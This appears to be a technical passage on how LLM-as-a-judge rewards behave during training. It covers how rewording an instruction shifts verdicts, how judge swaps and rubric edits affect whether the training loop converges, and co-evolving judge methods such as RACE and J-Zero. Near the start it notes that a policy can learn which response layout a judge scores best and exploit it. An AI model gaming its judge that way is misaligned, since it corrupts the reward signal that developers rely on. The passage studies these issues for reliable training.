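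*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests of response sensitivity that paraphrase a response or change its layout or length, then check that the score stays the same. If a judge fails these tests, the policy can learn which layout scores best and exploit it. But the previous section's bound for a frozen judge, ε ≤ RG/2, holds however unevenly the judge scores similar responses. Instruction sensitivity matters more for convergence, because developers may edit the instructions during training.

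### How often rewording changes a verdict

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks. The judges decided whether a statement was true (factuality), rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the passage that better answered a query (relevance), and picked the better of two responses (preference). Each item came with two differently worded instructions for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The agreement score is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave each judge the same instruction twice to see how often it agreed with itself.

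An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, always put the correct answer first when a judge had to choose between two, so a judge that always answered A looked both accurate and perfectly stable. The rebuilt version shows each pair in both orders.

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. Compared with repeating the same instruction, the average loss was 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Judges from one company tend to resemble each other, and after allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the 2 points that Bellibatlu and colleagues had set as practically meaningful. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, it fell to 7.4 points. The results for six of the judges on coherence show how much the judges differ:

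| Judge | Agreement across two wordings | Agreement with itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.840 | 0.902 | −0.062 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.832 | 0.904 | −0.072 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.736 | 0.916 | −0.180 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.720 | 0.742 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |

The last column can understate sensitivity to rewording when a judge is inconsistent under a fixed instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems almost unaffected by rewording, but it contradicts itself on about a quarter of the summaries even when the instruction stays the same, which leaves less agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They saw the same effect when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness instead of calling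 it directly. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its apparent loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

The mathematics explains why. Suppose that a judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two verdicts from different wordings match with probability Σpₖqₖ, while two from the same wording match, on average, with probability ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²). The difference is

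−½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

Squaring makes small shifts look even smaller. If rewording lowers the probability of YES from 0.9 to 0.7 on every item, the agreement score falls by only 4 points, although the average score (with YES as 1 and NO as 0) falls by 20. A noiseless judge that loses the same 4 points has changed its verdict on 4% of the items. The reward map consists of average scores, so the agreement score can understate the shift that matters for convergence. Taking the majority of many repeated verdicts removes most of the noise, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) a rewording still changed the majority on a quarter of the questions.

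### Larger and smaller edits

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used five equivalent instructions instead of two: an original and four paraphrases. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, scored the same answers under each instruction at a temperature close to zero. Agreement was measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs with an unchanged instruction gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the headline kappa is 0.24, while the paper's breakdown by judge and criterion averages 0.40. Human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. Judges agreed more on concrete criteria, such as whether an answer follows from the evidence (0.69), than on open-ended quality rated on a ten-point scale (0.28).

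Rewording the instruction also changed rankings. When a judge ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to questions from the SQuAD v2 dataset, their rank positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. In one dialogue test the ranking never changed. On the three datasets with human ratings, the default wording's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's. A developer who checks an edited instruction by its correlation with human ratings could easily miss large changes in individual scores.

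Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller edits to the judge's instructions. They added typos to five words, inserted three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an exam from the ability of the students. Choi and colleagues used it to estimate the underlying quality of each response from a judge's ratings under all versions of the instructions. For each version, they then measured how much quality varies among responses with the same rating. Their consistency measure is the standard deviation of this variation across versions, divided by its mean, and they treat values below 0.1 as acceptable.

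None of the seven judges met this standard on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o's value was 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.60. Values for judging images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Giving GPT-4o detailed instructions and asking it to reason before scoring lowered its value for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.01. But adding the request for reasoning to detailed instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's value from 0.21 to 0.47. These values do not measure shifts in the scores. If a typo raised every rating by exactly one point, the value would be zero, because the same responses would still share a rating.

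Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, simulated the effects of rubric changes by distorting the scores of ten judges, each with its own rubric. They made the scores harsher, more generous, closer to the middle, or higher or lower overall, all of which keep the responses in the same order. The R² of a plain average of the ten judges, measured against simulated human preferences, fell by up to 40%. Aggregation methods trained on preference data remained fairly stable because they had learned how each judge uses its scale. Subasic and colleagues found changed rankings, which suggests that real rewording does not always preserve the order of responses, so learned rescaling would probably correct only part of the problem.

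Newer judges are not always more stable. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a base prompt with a shorter and a longer one on roughly 250 items. The longer prompt changed 2.0% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, 4.4% of GLM-5.3's, 7.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 16.9% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. The items were easy for these models (GPT-5.5 judged all of them correctly with the base prompt), so more verdicts might change on harder items.

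An edit can also have little effect. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), safety scores under a reworded prompt correlated at 0.91 with the original scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for 1,000 medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of the verdicts changed in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA.

These experiments keep the responses fixed and change the prompt's wording. None of them compares two policies, so they do not estimate ε or ε_r. Whether instruction sensitivity affects convergence depends on how the developer chooses the instructions.

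### Fixed instructions

If the instructions never change during training, their wording introduces a fixed bias. As with any frozen judge, ε_r is zero, but the wording still affects which policy the loop converges to.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty weight τ is 0.1. Under one wording the judge gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.6. Under an equivalent wording it gives both 0.7. By the previous section's formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the best policy picks A 88% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second, so both loops converge but to different policies.

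### Instructions that depend on the policy

The situation changes when the policy's outputs influence the instructions. A developer may read a batch of outputs and clarify a sentence in the judge's prompt, or a program may rewrite the prompt. Some prompts also quote the policy's outputs as examples of good or bad answers.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on factuality show what this does to ε_r. The judge agreed with itself on all 250 items when the instruction stayed the same, but rewording changed its verdict on 11 of them (4.4%). With YES as 1 and NO as 0, the average change in score is 0.044, and the score of each of the 11 affected responses changes by 1. Now suppose that a developer switches from one wording to the other when some property of the policy's outputs, such as the share of long answers, crosses a threshold. Two policies on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily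 close together, but the change in scores stays the same:

| Distance between the policies | Average score change ÷ distance | Largest score change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 44 | 1,000 |

The reward sensitivity ε_r has to be at least as large as every number in the last column. These numbers grow without limit as the distance shrinks, so no finite ε_r exists. A more stable judge would have the same problem, because a single changed verdict produces the same last column. If the policy sometimes generates one of the affected responses, the distribution of judged data also jumps, so no finite ε exists either.

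Whether the loop settles then depends on where the threshold lies. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the developer uses the first wording while A makes up less than 70% of the outputs and the second wording otherwise. Training under the first wording raises the share of A to 88%, so the developer switches to the second wording. The share then falls to 50%, and the developer switches back. The cycle repeats forever, although both wordings ask for the same thing. With a threshold of 90%, the policy would settle at 88% and the developer would never switch.

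### Averaging over wordings

Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the verdicts from several paraphrases. If all the paraphrases are fixed, ε_r is zero, as it is with a single fixed wording. If one of five wordings depends on the policy, a change in that wording can move the average of the five YES/NO verdicts by at most 0.2 instead of 1. The numbers in the last column of the table then fall by a factor of five, to 2, 20 and 200, but they still grow without limit. If all five wordings change at once, for instance because they all quote the same output, the average can still move by 1.

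Majority voting doesn't even shrink the jump, because one changed verdict reverses the result when the vote is 3 to 2. Subasic and colleagues found that a score backed by more than half of the wordings matched human ratings better than the average did, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.54 on one dataset. Majority voting may therefore be a poor choice for a developer who needs the reward to change smoothly, even when it is more accurate than averaging.

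### Drawing the wording at random

Randomizing the prompt's wording can remove the jump, but only if the probability of each wording changes gradually with the policy. The developer must also draw a new wording for each score, so that the policy's reward is an average over the wordings. Suppose that when the policy changes by a distance d, the absolute changes in the wordings' probabilities sum to at most c·d. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score of any response then changes by at most c·d/2, so ε_r ≤ c/2.

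This covers judges whose prompts quote the policy's responses. If each prompt quotes one newly sampled response to the question, the probability of each version of the prompt equals the policy's probability of writing that response, so c = 1 and ε_r ≤ 1/2, the same bound as for comparison outputs in the previous section. With m independently sampled quotations, ε_r ≤ m/2. Quoting the policy's most common response brings back the jump, just as greedy decoding does.

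If the developer draws one wording for a whole round, the average over possible draws is still smooth, but the policy trains against only the wording drawn. The next round may use another wording, which would change the target again.

To guarantee convergence, ε_r must be small enough as well as finite. For the best policy under the KL penalty, changing every score by at most Δ changes the probabilities by a total of at most Δ/τ. If the developer trains the policy to this optimum in every round, each round multiplies the distance between two policies by at most ε_r/τ, so the loop converges if ε_r is less than τ.

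In the example, τ is 0.1 and each answer's score differs by 0.1 between the two wordings. If the probability of using the second wording rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of A goes from 60% to 80%, ε_r is 0.25, which is above τ, and a loop that starts at 50% still alternates between 50% and 88%. If the probability rises more slowly, from 0 at a 40% share to 1 at a 100% share, ε_r is 0.083 and the loop settles at a share of about 72%.

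### Estimating the reward sensitivity

A developer whose instructions depend on the policy can estimate ε_r with an experiment on saved versions of the policy (checkpoints):

1. Take two nearby checkpoints from the same training run and estimate the distance between them. To do this for a given prompt, sample half of the responses from each checkpoint. For each response, divide the absolute difference between its probabilities under the two checkpoints by the mean of those probabilities. The average of these ratios estimates the summed absolute change in probabilities.
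2. Rebuild the judge's instructions separately for each checkpoint, using the same procedure as in training, including any human editing, automatic rewriting and quoted outputs.
3. Score one fixed set of responses with both versions of the instructions, repeating each score enough times to average out the judge's noise. Because the responses are the same, any difference comes from the instructions.
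4. Divide the largest change in any response's average score by the distance between the checkpoints.
5. Repeat the experiment with pairs of checkpoints that are closer together and further apart.

If ε_r is finite, the ratio should stay roughly constant as the distance shrinks. If the ratio doubles each time the distance halves, the scores are probably jumping.

Noise can produce the same pattern. The difference between two averages of 100 YES/NO verdicts has a standard error of up to 0.07. At a distance of 0.01, an error of 0.07 adds 7 to the ratio, even if the true ε_r is zero. Picking the largest change among many responses makes the error larger still. The developer should therefore use new judge calls to rescore the responses whose scores changed most, and rebuild the instructions twice from the same checkpoint to see how much they vary when the policy stays the same.

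If the new instructions raise the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, the best policy stays the same, so the change does not matter for convergence. For the comparison with τ, the developer can therefore replace the largest change with half the difference between the largest and smallest changes for each prompt, counting decreases as negative.

Apart from noise, each ratio is a lower bound on ε_r, because ε_r is the maximum over all pairs of policies and all responses. A single pair with a ratio of 100 therefore disproves the claim that ε_r is at most 10, but low ratios in a sample don't prove an upper bound, because untested pairs or responses could have higher ratios.

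Thresholds are particularly easy to miss. In the two-answer example, checkpoints at a distance of 0.01 differ by 0.005 in their share of A, so a randomly placed pair has a 1 in 200 chance of falling on opposite sides of a given threshold. There is a 61% chance that 100 such pairs would all show no change. Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after each actual edit is more efficient. When a program edits the instructions, the developer can also check the program's code for thresholds and for steps that select the most common or highest-scoring output.

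The estimate covers only the policies the training run visited and the responses in the fixed set, while the theorem's constant covers all policies. The narrower range can be enough to predict whether a particular run will settle, provided the loop never leaves the region where the ratio stays below the required limit.

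## Judge version swaps and rubric changes during training

Developers often have reason to change the judge during a long training effort. Some changes have nothing to do with the policy, such as when a provider withdraws the model behind the judge or a team moves all its projects to a newer model. Others respond to the policy's behaviour, such as when a developer notices padded answers and rewrites the rubric to penalise length. The two kinds of change violate different assumptions of the convergence theorems, and a remedy for one violation can worsen the other.

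To tell whether a judge change depends on the date or on the policy, a developer can ask whether the same change would have happened under a different policy. If it would have, the judge depends only on the date. The reward sensitivity ε_r is then zero on any given day, but the same policy receives different scores before and after the change, so the fixed-map assumption fails. If the policy's behaviour caused the change, the scores depend on the policy, and a sudden revision can leave no finite ε_r, as the previous section showed for edited instructions. Timing alone does not settle the question, because a team could revise its rubric every Monday based on what the policy produced the week before.

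### Swaps that follow the calendar

A developer who runs an open-weight judge on their own hardware decides when to swap it. With a hosted judge, the provider can also change the model. If the developer requests the judge by a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model, the scores may change mid-run. Requesting a specific dated version prevents this until the provider retires that version. Rescoring a stored set of responses at regular intervals will reveal most unannounced changes. Between swaps, the judge is frozen, so all the results derived for a frozen judge in earlier sections still hold.

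The size of the change depends on how closely the two judges are related. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) retrained one judge ten times in short bursts and tested every version on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. Overall accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. It rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on the hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style, and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on the easy pairs. These net changes understate how many verdicts changed, because newly correct and newly wrong verdicts cancel out. At least 4.77% of the verdicts on hard pairs must have changed between the first version and the last.

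Replacing the model altogether can change far more. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model to write rubrics and then had two judges apply them. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the rubrics scored 35.0 with Qwen3-1.7B as judge and 62.2 with GPT-5.4. An ordinary upgrade is likely to fall between these cases, because a provider's consecutive releases probably resemble each other less than Chu and colleagues' ten versions do, but more than Qwen3-1.7B resembles GPT-5.4.

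The effect of a judge swap on convergence depends on how far it moves the policy that training leads to. Chu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model under two frozen judges from one family, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. On open-ended tasks, the model's average score rose from 9.58 to 16.37 under the larger judge and to 19.58 under the smaller one, a gain nearly 50% larger. On tasks with checkable answers, the two policies finished within 0.7 points of each other. Benchmark averages are a crude measure of the distance between policies, since two policies with equal scores can write very different responses, but the gap on open-ended tasks shows that a swap within one family can noticeably change the policy that training leads to.

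### How far behind the policy falls

The first section bounded the error when the stable point drifts a little in every round. A judge swap moves it all at once and then leaves it alone for a while. Suppose that each swap moves the stable point by at most δ, that K rounds pass between swaps, and that the loop has the same contraction factor ρ under every judge. Let eₙ be the policy's distance from the current stable point just before the nth swap. The swap adds at most δ to this distance, and the K rounds that follow multiply the total by at most ρᴷ:

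eₙ₊₁ ≤ ρᴷ(eₙ + δ).

Repeating this step forgets the starting distance, and the error approaches the value at which e = ρᴷ(e + δ). In the long run, therefore, the error just before a swap is at most

ρᴷδ / (1 − ρᴷ).

With δ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Contraction factor | Swap every round (K = 1) | Every 5 rounds | Every 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.032 | below 0.00001 |
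| ρ = 0.8 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.012 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 19 | 3.4 | 0.56 |

The bound is larger by δ just after a swap than just before it. For K = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the bound just after a swap is 5δ, the same as the first section's formula gives for steady drift. To keep the error before each swap below a tenth of δ, a developer has to leave at least 11 rounds between swaps when ρ is 0.8, 23 when it is 0.9 and 239 when it is 0.99.

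The policy falls this far behind only if every swap moves the stable point in the same direction, for example because each new judge favours slightly shorter answers than the last. If a developer alternates between two judges, the policy stays between their stable points, and the error just before a swap settles at ρᴷδ/(1 + ρᴷ). For ρ = 0.8 and a swap in every round, that is 0.44δ instead of 4δ.

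After a calendar swap, ρ has an unusual meaning because the error comes entirely from slow training. As with any frozen judge, exact training would reach the new stable point in one round, so ρ would be zero. If each round instead moves the policy only a fraction η of the way to its target, the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − η, so a policy that moves a fifth of the way has ρ = 0.8. The formula does not determine δ, because how far a given change in scores moves the stable point depends on the curvature of the training problem, which the next section covers.

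### Phasing in a new judge

A developer can replace a judge gradually by scoring responses with both judges and shifting weight from the old scores to the new ones. Suppose the weight on the new judge rises by 5 percentage points per round for 20 rounds, and the stable point moves by 0.05δ each round. With ρ = 0.8, the policy is then never more than 0.25δ from the current stable point, whereas an abrupt swap starts it at a distance of δ.

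Phasing in the new judge delays convergence. After 20 rounds, the policy that went through an abrupt swap is within 0.012δ of the new stable point, while the policy trained with the blended judge is still 0.2δ away. Phasing in helps when a large mismatch is itself harmful, for instance when the new judge gives nearly all of the old policy's responses the same low score, leaving the policy little to learn from. It has no benefit if the developer cares only about the final policy.

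The steps are rarely equal in practice. In the previous section's example, the best policy picks answer A 88% of the time under one wording of the instructions and 50% under the other. Raising the weight on the second wording to 25%, 50% and 75% lowers that share to 82%, 73% and 62%. The shift per step grows from 6 points to 12 because the same change in scores moves a policy more when it is near 50% than when it strongly favors one answer.

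Scoring every response with both judges doubles the number of judge calls during the transition. A developer can avoid this by picking one judge at random for each response, as with the wordings in the previous section, and using the blend weight as the probability of picking the new judge. This makes individual scores noisier. In both schemes, the weights have to depend only on the date, because if the developer speeds up the transition when the policy scores badly, the reward depends on the policy again.

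Many judges change in a way that depends on both the date and the policy, because each version starts from the last and is partly adjusted to the policy's latest outputs. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for environments that change like this. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The rewards and probabilities in each round depend on the policy the developer has just deployed and on those of the previous round.

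The constant ι caps how far the environment moves in response to each unit of change in the policy. The carry-over constant, written κ here, caps how much of the difference between two environments survives into the next round, and it has to be below 1. Because κ is below 1, the environment approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started if the developer keeps deploying the same policy. Rank and colleagues call a policy stable if it is optimal in the limit environment it produces.

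By their theorem, repeated retraining converges to such a policy if the training objective includes a strong enough quadratic penalty. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of (1 + κ)/2 per round, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 16 rounds when κ is 0.5 and about 90 when κ is 0.9. However, the required penalty grows with the number of states to the power 5/2. For a language model that writes one token at a time, every possible partial text is a state, so no practical penalty would meet the requirement. The result shows that a gradually changing judge is compatible with convergence in principle, but it gives developers no guidance on configuring a training run.

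Surprisingly, it also requires a stronger penalty for plain retraining when the judge changes more slowly. Suppose that in each round the judge's scores move a fraction b of the way towards the target scores for the current policy, and that these targets change by at most L per unit change in the policy. Then κ = 1 − b and ι = bL. For plain retraining, the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κ), which is 1/b. Rank and colleagues also analyse delayed retraining, in which the developer keeps one policy deployed for several rounds while the environment catches up. Its penalty grows with ι/(1 − κ), which equals L at any pace, because waiting gives the judge time to complete its response. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the next example a slower judge does help.

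### Rubric changes that the policy sets off

When the data change discontinuously with the deployed model, repeated retraining may have no stable model to converge to. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and training minimises its squared distance from the outcome. The outcome is always 1 when θ is below 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. Deploying θ = 1 produces only zeros, so retraining returns 0, and deploying θ = 0 produces only ones, so retraining returns 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, and no stable model exists. The model with the lowest loss on the data it produces is θ = 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, while θ = 0 and θ = 1 each have a loss of 1, the largest possible.

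A rubric can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a developer wants a mix of long and short answers, and uses a rubric that rewards detail while at most half of the policy's answers are long and brevity otherwise. If the developer trains the policy fully in each round, all of its answers become long, the rubric switches to brevity, all of its answers become short, and the rubric switches back. (A random choice between the two policies can be stable in a weaker sense, which a later section explains.)

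Now replace the switch with a gradual blend of the two criteria, so that the emphasis on brevity rises steadily with the share of long answers. Let x be that share, and suppose that full retraining gives the new share

1/2 − k(x − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. The slope k measures how strongly the rubric and the retrained policy together push back against a deviation from an even split. Full retraining multiplies the deviation by −k in each round, so the share overshoots to the other side every time. The overshoots shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For a policy with a KL penalty and a reference model that writes long and short answers equally often, k near the even split equals ε_r/τ, so this agrees with the previous section's condition that ε_r be less than τ.

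The picture changes if the policy moves only a fraction η of the way to its new target in each round. The deviation is then multiplied by

(1 − η) + η(−k) = 1 − η(1 + k),

which lies between −1 and 1 whenever η is below 2/(1 + k). For k = 4 the threshold is 0.4. Starting from 60% long answers, the shares develop like this:

| Fraction of the way per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
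|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 60% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| η = 0.5 | 60% | 35% | 67.5% | 33.8% | 66.9% | 33.4% |
| η = 0.3 | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| η = 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.3% |

The convergence theorem for full retraining does not cover a slope of 4, but the loop still settles from any starting share when each update moves only a fraction η = 0.3 or 0.1 of the way to the fully retrained model. For a quadratic loss, penalising distance from the previous model has the same effect, which may explain why Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's penalised retraining settled in their credit simulation.

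When the rubric switches abruptly, the share of long answers keeps oscillating however small the step size η is, because a jump corresponds to an infinite slope k and the threshold 2/(1 + k) falls to zero. Smaller steps do make the oscillation smaller. With the original detail-or-brevity switch, the share ends up alternating between (1 − η)/(2 − η) and 1/(2 − η). For η = 0.1, that is between 47.4% and 52.6%, which a developer may find acceptable.

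Small steps work here because the rubric pushes against the policy's habit. If the judge instead rewards whatever the policy already does more of, the sign of k flips and each round multiplies the deviation by 1 + η(k − 1). For k above 1 this factor exceeds 1 however small η is, so the policy drifts to one extreme, only more slowly. The alignment collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe is feedback of this reinforcing kind. A general theorem has to allow for both directions, and the guarantee by Perdomo and colleagues for gradient steps is in fact narrower than the one for full retraining. It requires

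ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)),

where η is the size of the gradient step. When β = γ, this means that ε has to be below 1/2, compared with 1 for full retraining. The extra room in the rubric example comes from knowing which way the judge pushes.

Delay narrows the range of η for which the share of long answers settles. If the developer revises the rubric using outputs from the previous round, the share settles only when η is below 1/k. For k = 4, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25, so a policy that moves 30% of the way per round would converge with an up-to-date rubric but oscillate with one that is a round old.

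Phasing in a rubric can replace small policy steps. Suppose the developer trains the policy fully in each round but moves the rubric only a fraction b of the way to its new blend. While the shares stay between the cut-offs and respond in proportion to the blend, the new share is again a mix of the old share and the target, with b replacing η. The loop converges when b is below 2/(1 + k).

Both remedies slow the loop's response to a scheduled judge swap. Under a frozen judge, a policy that moves 10% of the way per round keeps 90% of its error each round. If the judge changes every 5 rounds, the earlier formula allows an error of 1.4δ just before each swap, compared with 0.03δ for a policy that moves half the way. Developers therefore have a reason to train in small steps if they expect rubric edits to cause overshooting, and in larger steps if they expect frequent judge upgrades.

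### Training methods that rewrite the judge

Several training methods published in 2026 deliberately change the judge so that it can still tell the policy's responses apart as they improve. They include Chen and colleagues' Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution (RACE) and J-Zero, as well as a method for agents that answer questions by searching, introduced in *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In all three, how the judge changes depends on the policy's outputs, even where the timing follows a schedule.

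| Method | When the judge changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| ARCO (Tian and colleagues) | With every batch | Preset learning rates, a KL penalty on the rubric text, and step scores that have to add up to the task's outcome |
| RACE (Chen and colleagues) | When too many responses get the same high reward | A small learning rate, a weak KL penalty, and a negative reward for reversing earlier rankings |
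| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | Once per iteration, after 15 steps of policy training | Eight steps with half the policy's learning rate, and no KL penalty |

None of these methods directly limits how much a response's score can change between successive judge versions, so none guarantees a small ε_r.

In ARCO, a trainable rubric model writes three criteria for each search or answer the agent produces and scores the step from −1 to 1. The agent and the rubric model then both learn from the same batch. The rubric model's loss is the squared difference between the sum of its step scores and the outcome, which is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. This ties the sum to a fixed target that doesn't depend on any judge, but it doesn't determine how the sum is divided among the steps. If a successful attempt has two steps, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as scores of 0 and 1, but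 the second step earns twice as much reward with scores of 0 and 1.

Tian and colleagues add KL penalties that keep the agent and the rubric model close to frozen copies of themselves from the start of training. The rubric model's penalty applies only to the wording of the criteria, so the part of the network that turns them into scores can still change freely. The agent's reward also switches once, on a fixed schedule. The agent trains on the outcome alone for the first few epochs, which gives the rubric model time to adapt, and then switches to the step scores.

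With Qwen3-4B as the agent, ARCO answered 42.8% of 500 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for an alternative with a frozen step-scoring model and 38.0% for a version of ARCO with three fixed criteria. These figures come from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the evaluation questions after the switch, so they measure peak accuracy and don't show whether the agent maintained it. Tian and colleagues list the fixed pace among their method's limitations and leave schedules that react to drift for future work.

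RACE uses the rewards to decide when to revise the rubric. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training uses only the differences between their rewards, so the policy learns nothing when all eight are equal. RACE switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer when the smoothed share of prompts with high and nearly equal rewards passes a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back when the average rubric reward has improved by no more than 0.005 between two windows of five steps. It adjusts both thresholds during training to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12.

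A threshold would normally rule out a finite ε_r, but crossing the one in RACE starts a series of small rubric updates rather than replacing the rubric, so two nearly identical policies on either side of it differ at first by a single rubric update. The judge that applies the rubrics, Qwen3-1.7B, stays frozen throughout. The rubrics still change outside the rubric phases because the same network answers prompts and writes rubrics, so every policy update shifts them.

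The feedback in RACE also differs from the detail-or-brevity example. A new rubric earns reward for widening the gap between two stored responses in the order the old rubric ranked them, and loses reward for reversing that order. This discourages the reversals that make a loop alternate, but it can strengthen a ranking that was wrong from the start. The feedback may also be delayed, because the stored pairs come from a pool of 2,048 entries. If a quarter of the 64 prompts in each step supplied a pair, the pool would hold pairs from about 130 policy steps, more than a quarter of the 500 in the run.

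Chen and colleagues found no sign that the revisions taper off. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, so rubric revisions became more frequent. Automatic threshold adjustment may explain part of the shortening. The share of prompts with eight identical rewards was 24.2% at step 50 and 22.4% at step 700, while the average spread of rewards within a prompt fell from 0.073 to 0.064. A comparison method that alternates between 50 policy steps and 50 rubric steps produced more identical rewards, with shares of 27% to 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

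One criterion seems to return in the rubrics for a geometry problem that asks for the largest rectangle with a given perimeter. At step 50 the rubric required the policy to explain why the best rectangle is a square, at step 350 it accepted any valid argument, and at step 700 it required the explanation about the square again. The method samples its rubrics at random, so one prompt is not enough to tell a cycle from chance.

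When Chen and colleagues made revisions in RACE more frequent by shortening the target phases to 10 and 5 steps, the policy's average over eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 71.4. The tracking formula predicts larger errors when changes are more frequent, but the average could have fallen for other reasons, and the experiment did not measure the distance to any stable point.

J-Zero trains three models in turn. A Challenger writes tasks meant to be difficult for the Solver, the Solver learns to answer them, and a reward model scores the answers. In each iteration, the reward model trains on pairs of responses ranked by how they were produced, not by its own scores. Half of the pairs rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, and the other half rank an answer assembled from solved subtasks above the Solver's direct answer.

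These labels were unreliable at first. In the first iteration, Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside judge, preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of decided comparisons and the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9%, so it agreed with about 55% of the labels overall. From the fourth iteration, it preferred the assembled answer more than half of the time, and later 70% to 80% of the time. Early updates may therefore have moved the reward model's scores in a direction that later updates reversed, although the model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose in every iteration.

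With the retrained reward model, the Solver improved through all ten iterations, both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. With a frozen reward model, it performed about as well for three iterations and then levelled off, ending 1.66 points lower on the checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on the open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues interpret the plateau as the point at which the frozen judge could no longer tell good responses from bad. In the terms of the convergence theorems, the run with the frozen judge appears to have settled, while the run with the retrained judge had not reached a stable point by its tenth iteration. It is unknown whether that run would have settled later or begun to oscillate, because Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its average score on either kind of task began to fall and kept the best checkpoint before the decline.

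## Strong convexity when the learner is a neural network

How far a change in the judge's scores moves the stable point depends on the curvature of the training objective. If the objective has a sharp peak, a small change in the scores shifts the peak slightly, but if it is nearly flat, the same change can move the best policy from one extreme to the other. The convergence theorem rules out flat objectives by requiring strong convexity (γ > 0). Reward training with a neural network does not meet this requirement by itself, because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and neither convex nor concave in the network's weights.

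### Expected reward has no curvature of its own

For a single prompt, the policy's expected reward is the sum over all responses y of π(y)·s(y), the probability of each response times its score. If the scores are fixed, this sum is linear in the probabilities. For example, if answer A scores 0.7 and answer B scores 0.6, a policy that picks A with probability p and B otherwise has expected reward 0.6 + 0.1p, which is highest at p = 1. If the scores are swapped, the maximum is at p = 0.

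The switch happens as soon as B's score exceeds A's by any amount. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for reinforcement learning in general. The proof starts with a reward function under which several actions tie for best, then raises the value of one of them by an arbitrarily small amount. The optimal policy now always takes that action. If the policy previously chose evenly among m tied actions, its total-variation distance from the new optimal policy is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

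Xu argues that such ties are common in reasoning tasks, where many lines of argument lead to the right answer. Judges with coarse scales create more ties. In Chen and colleagues' RACE runs, more than a fifth of the prompts received eight identical rewards. If a judge changes even slightly between rounds, the optimal policy for those prompts can change completely, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a linear loss.

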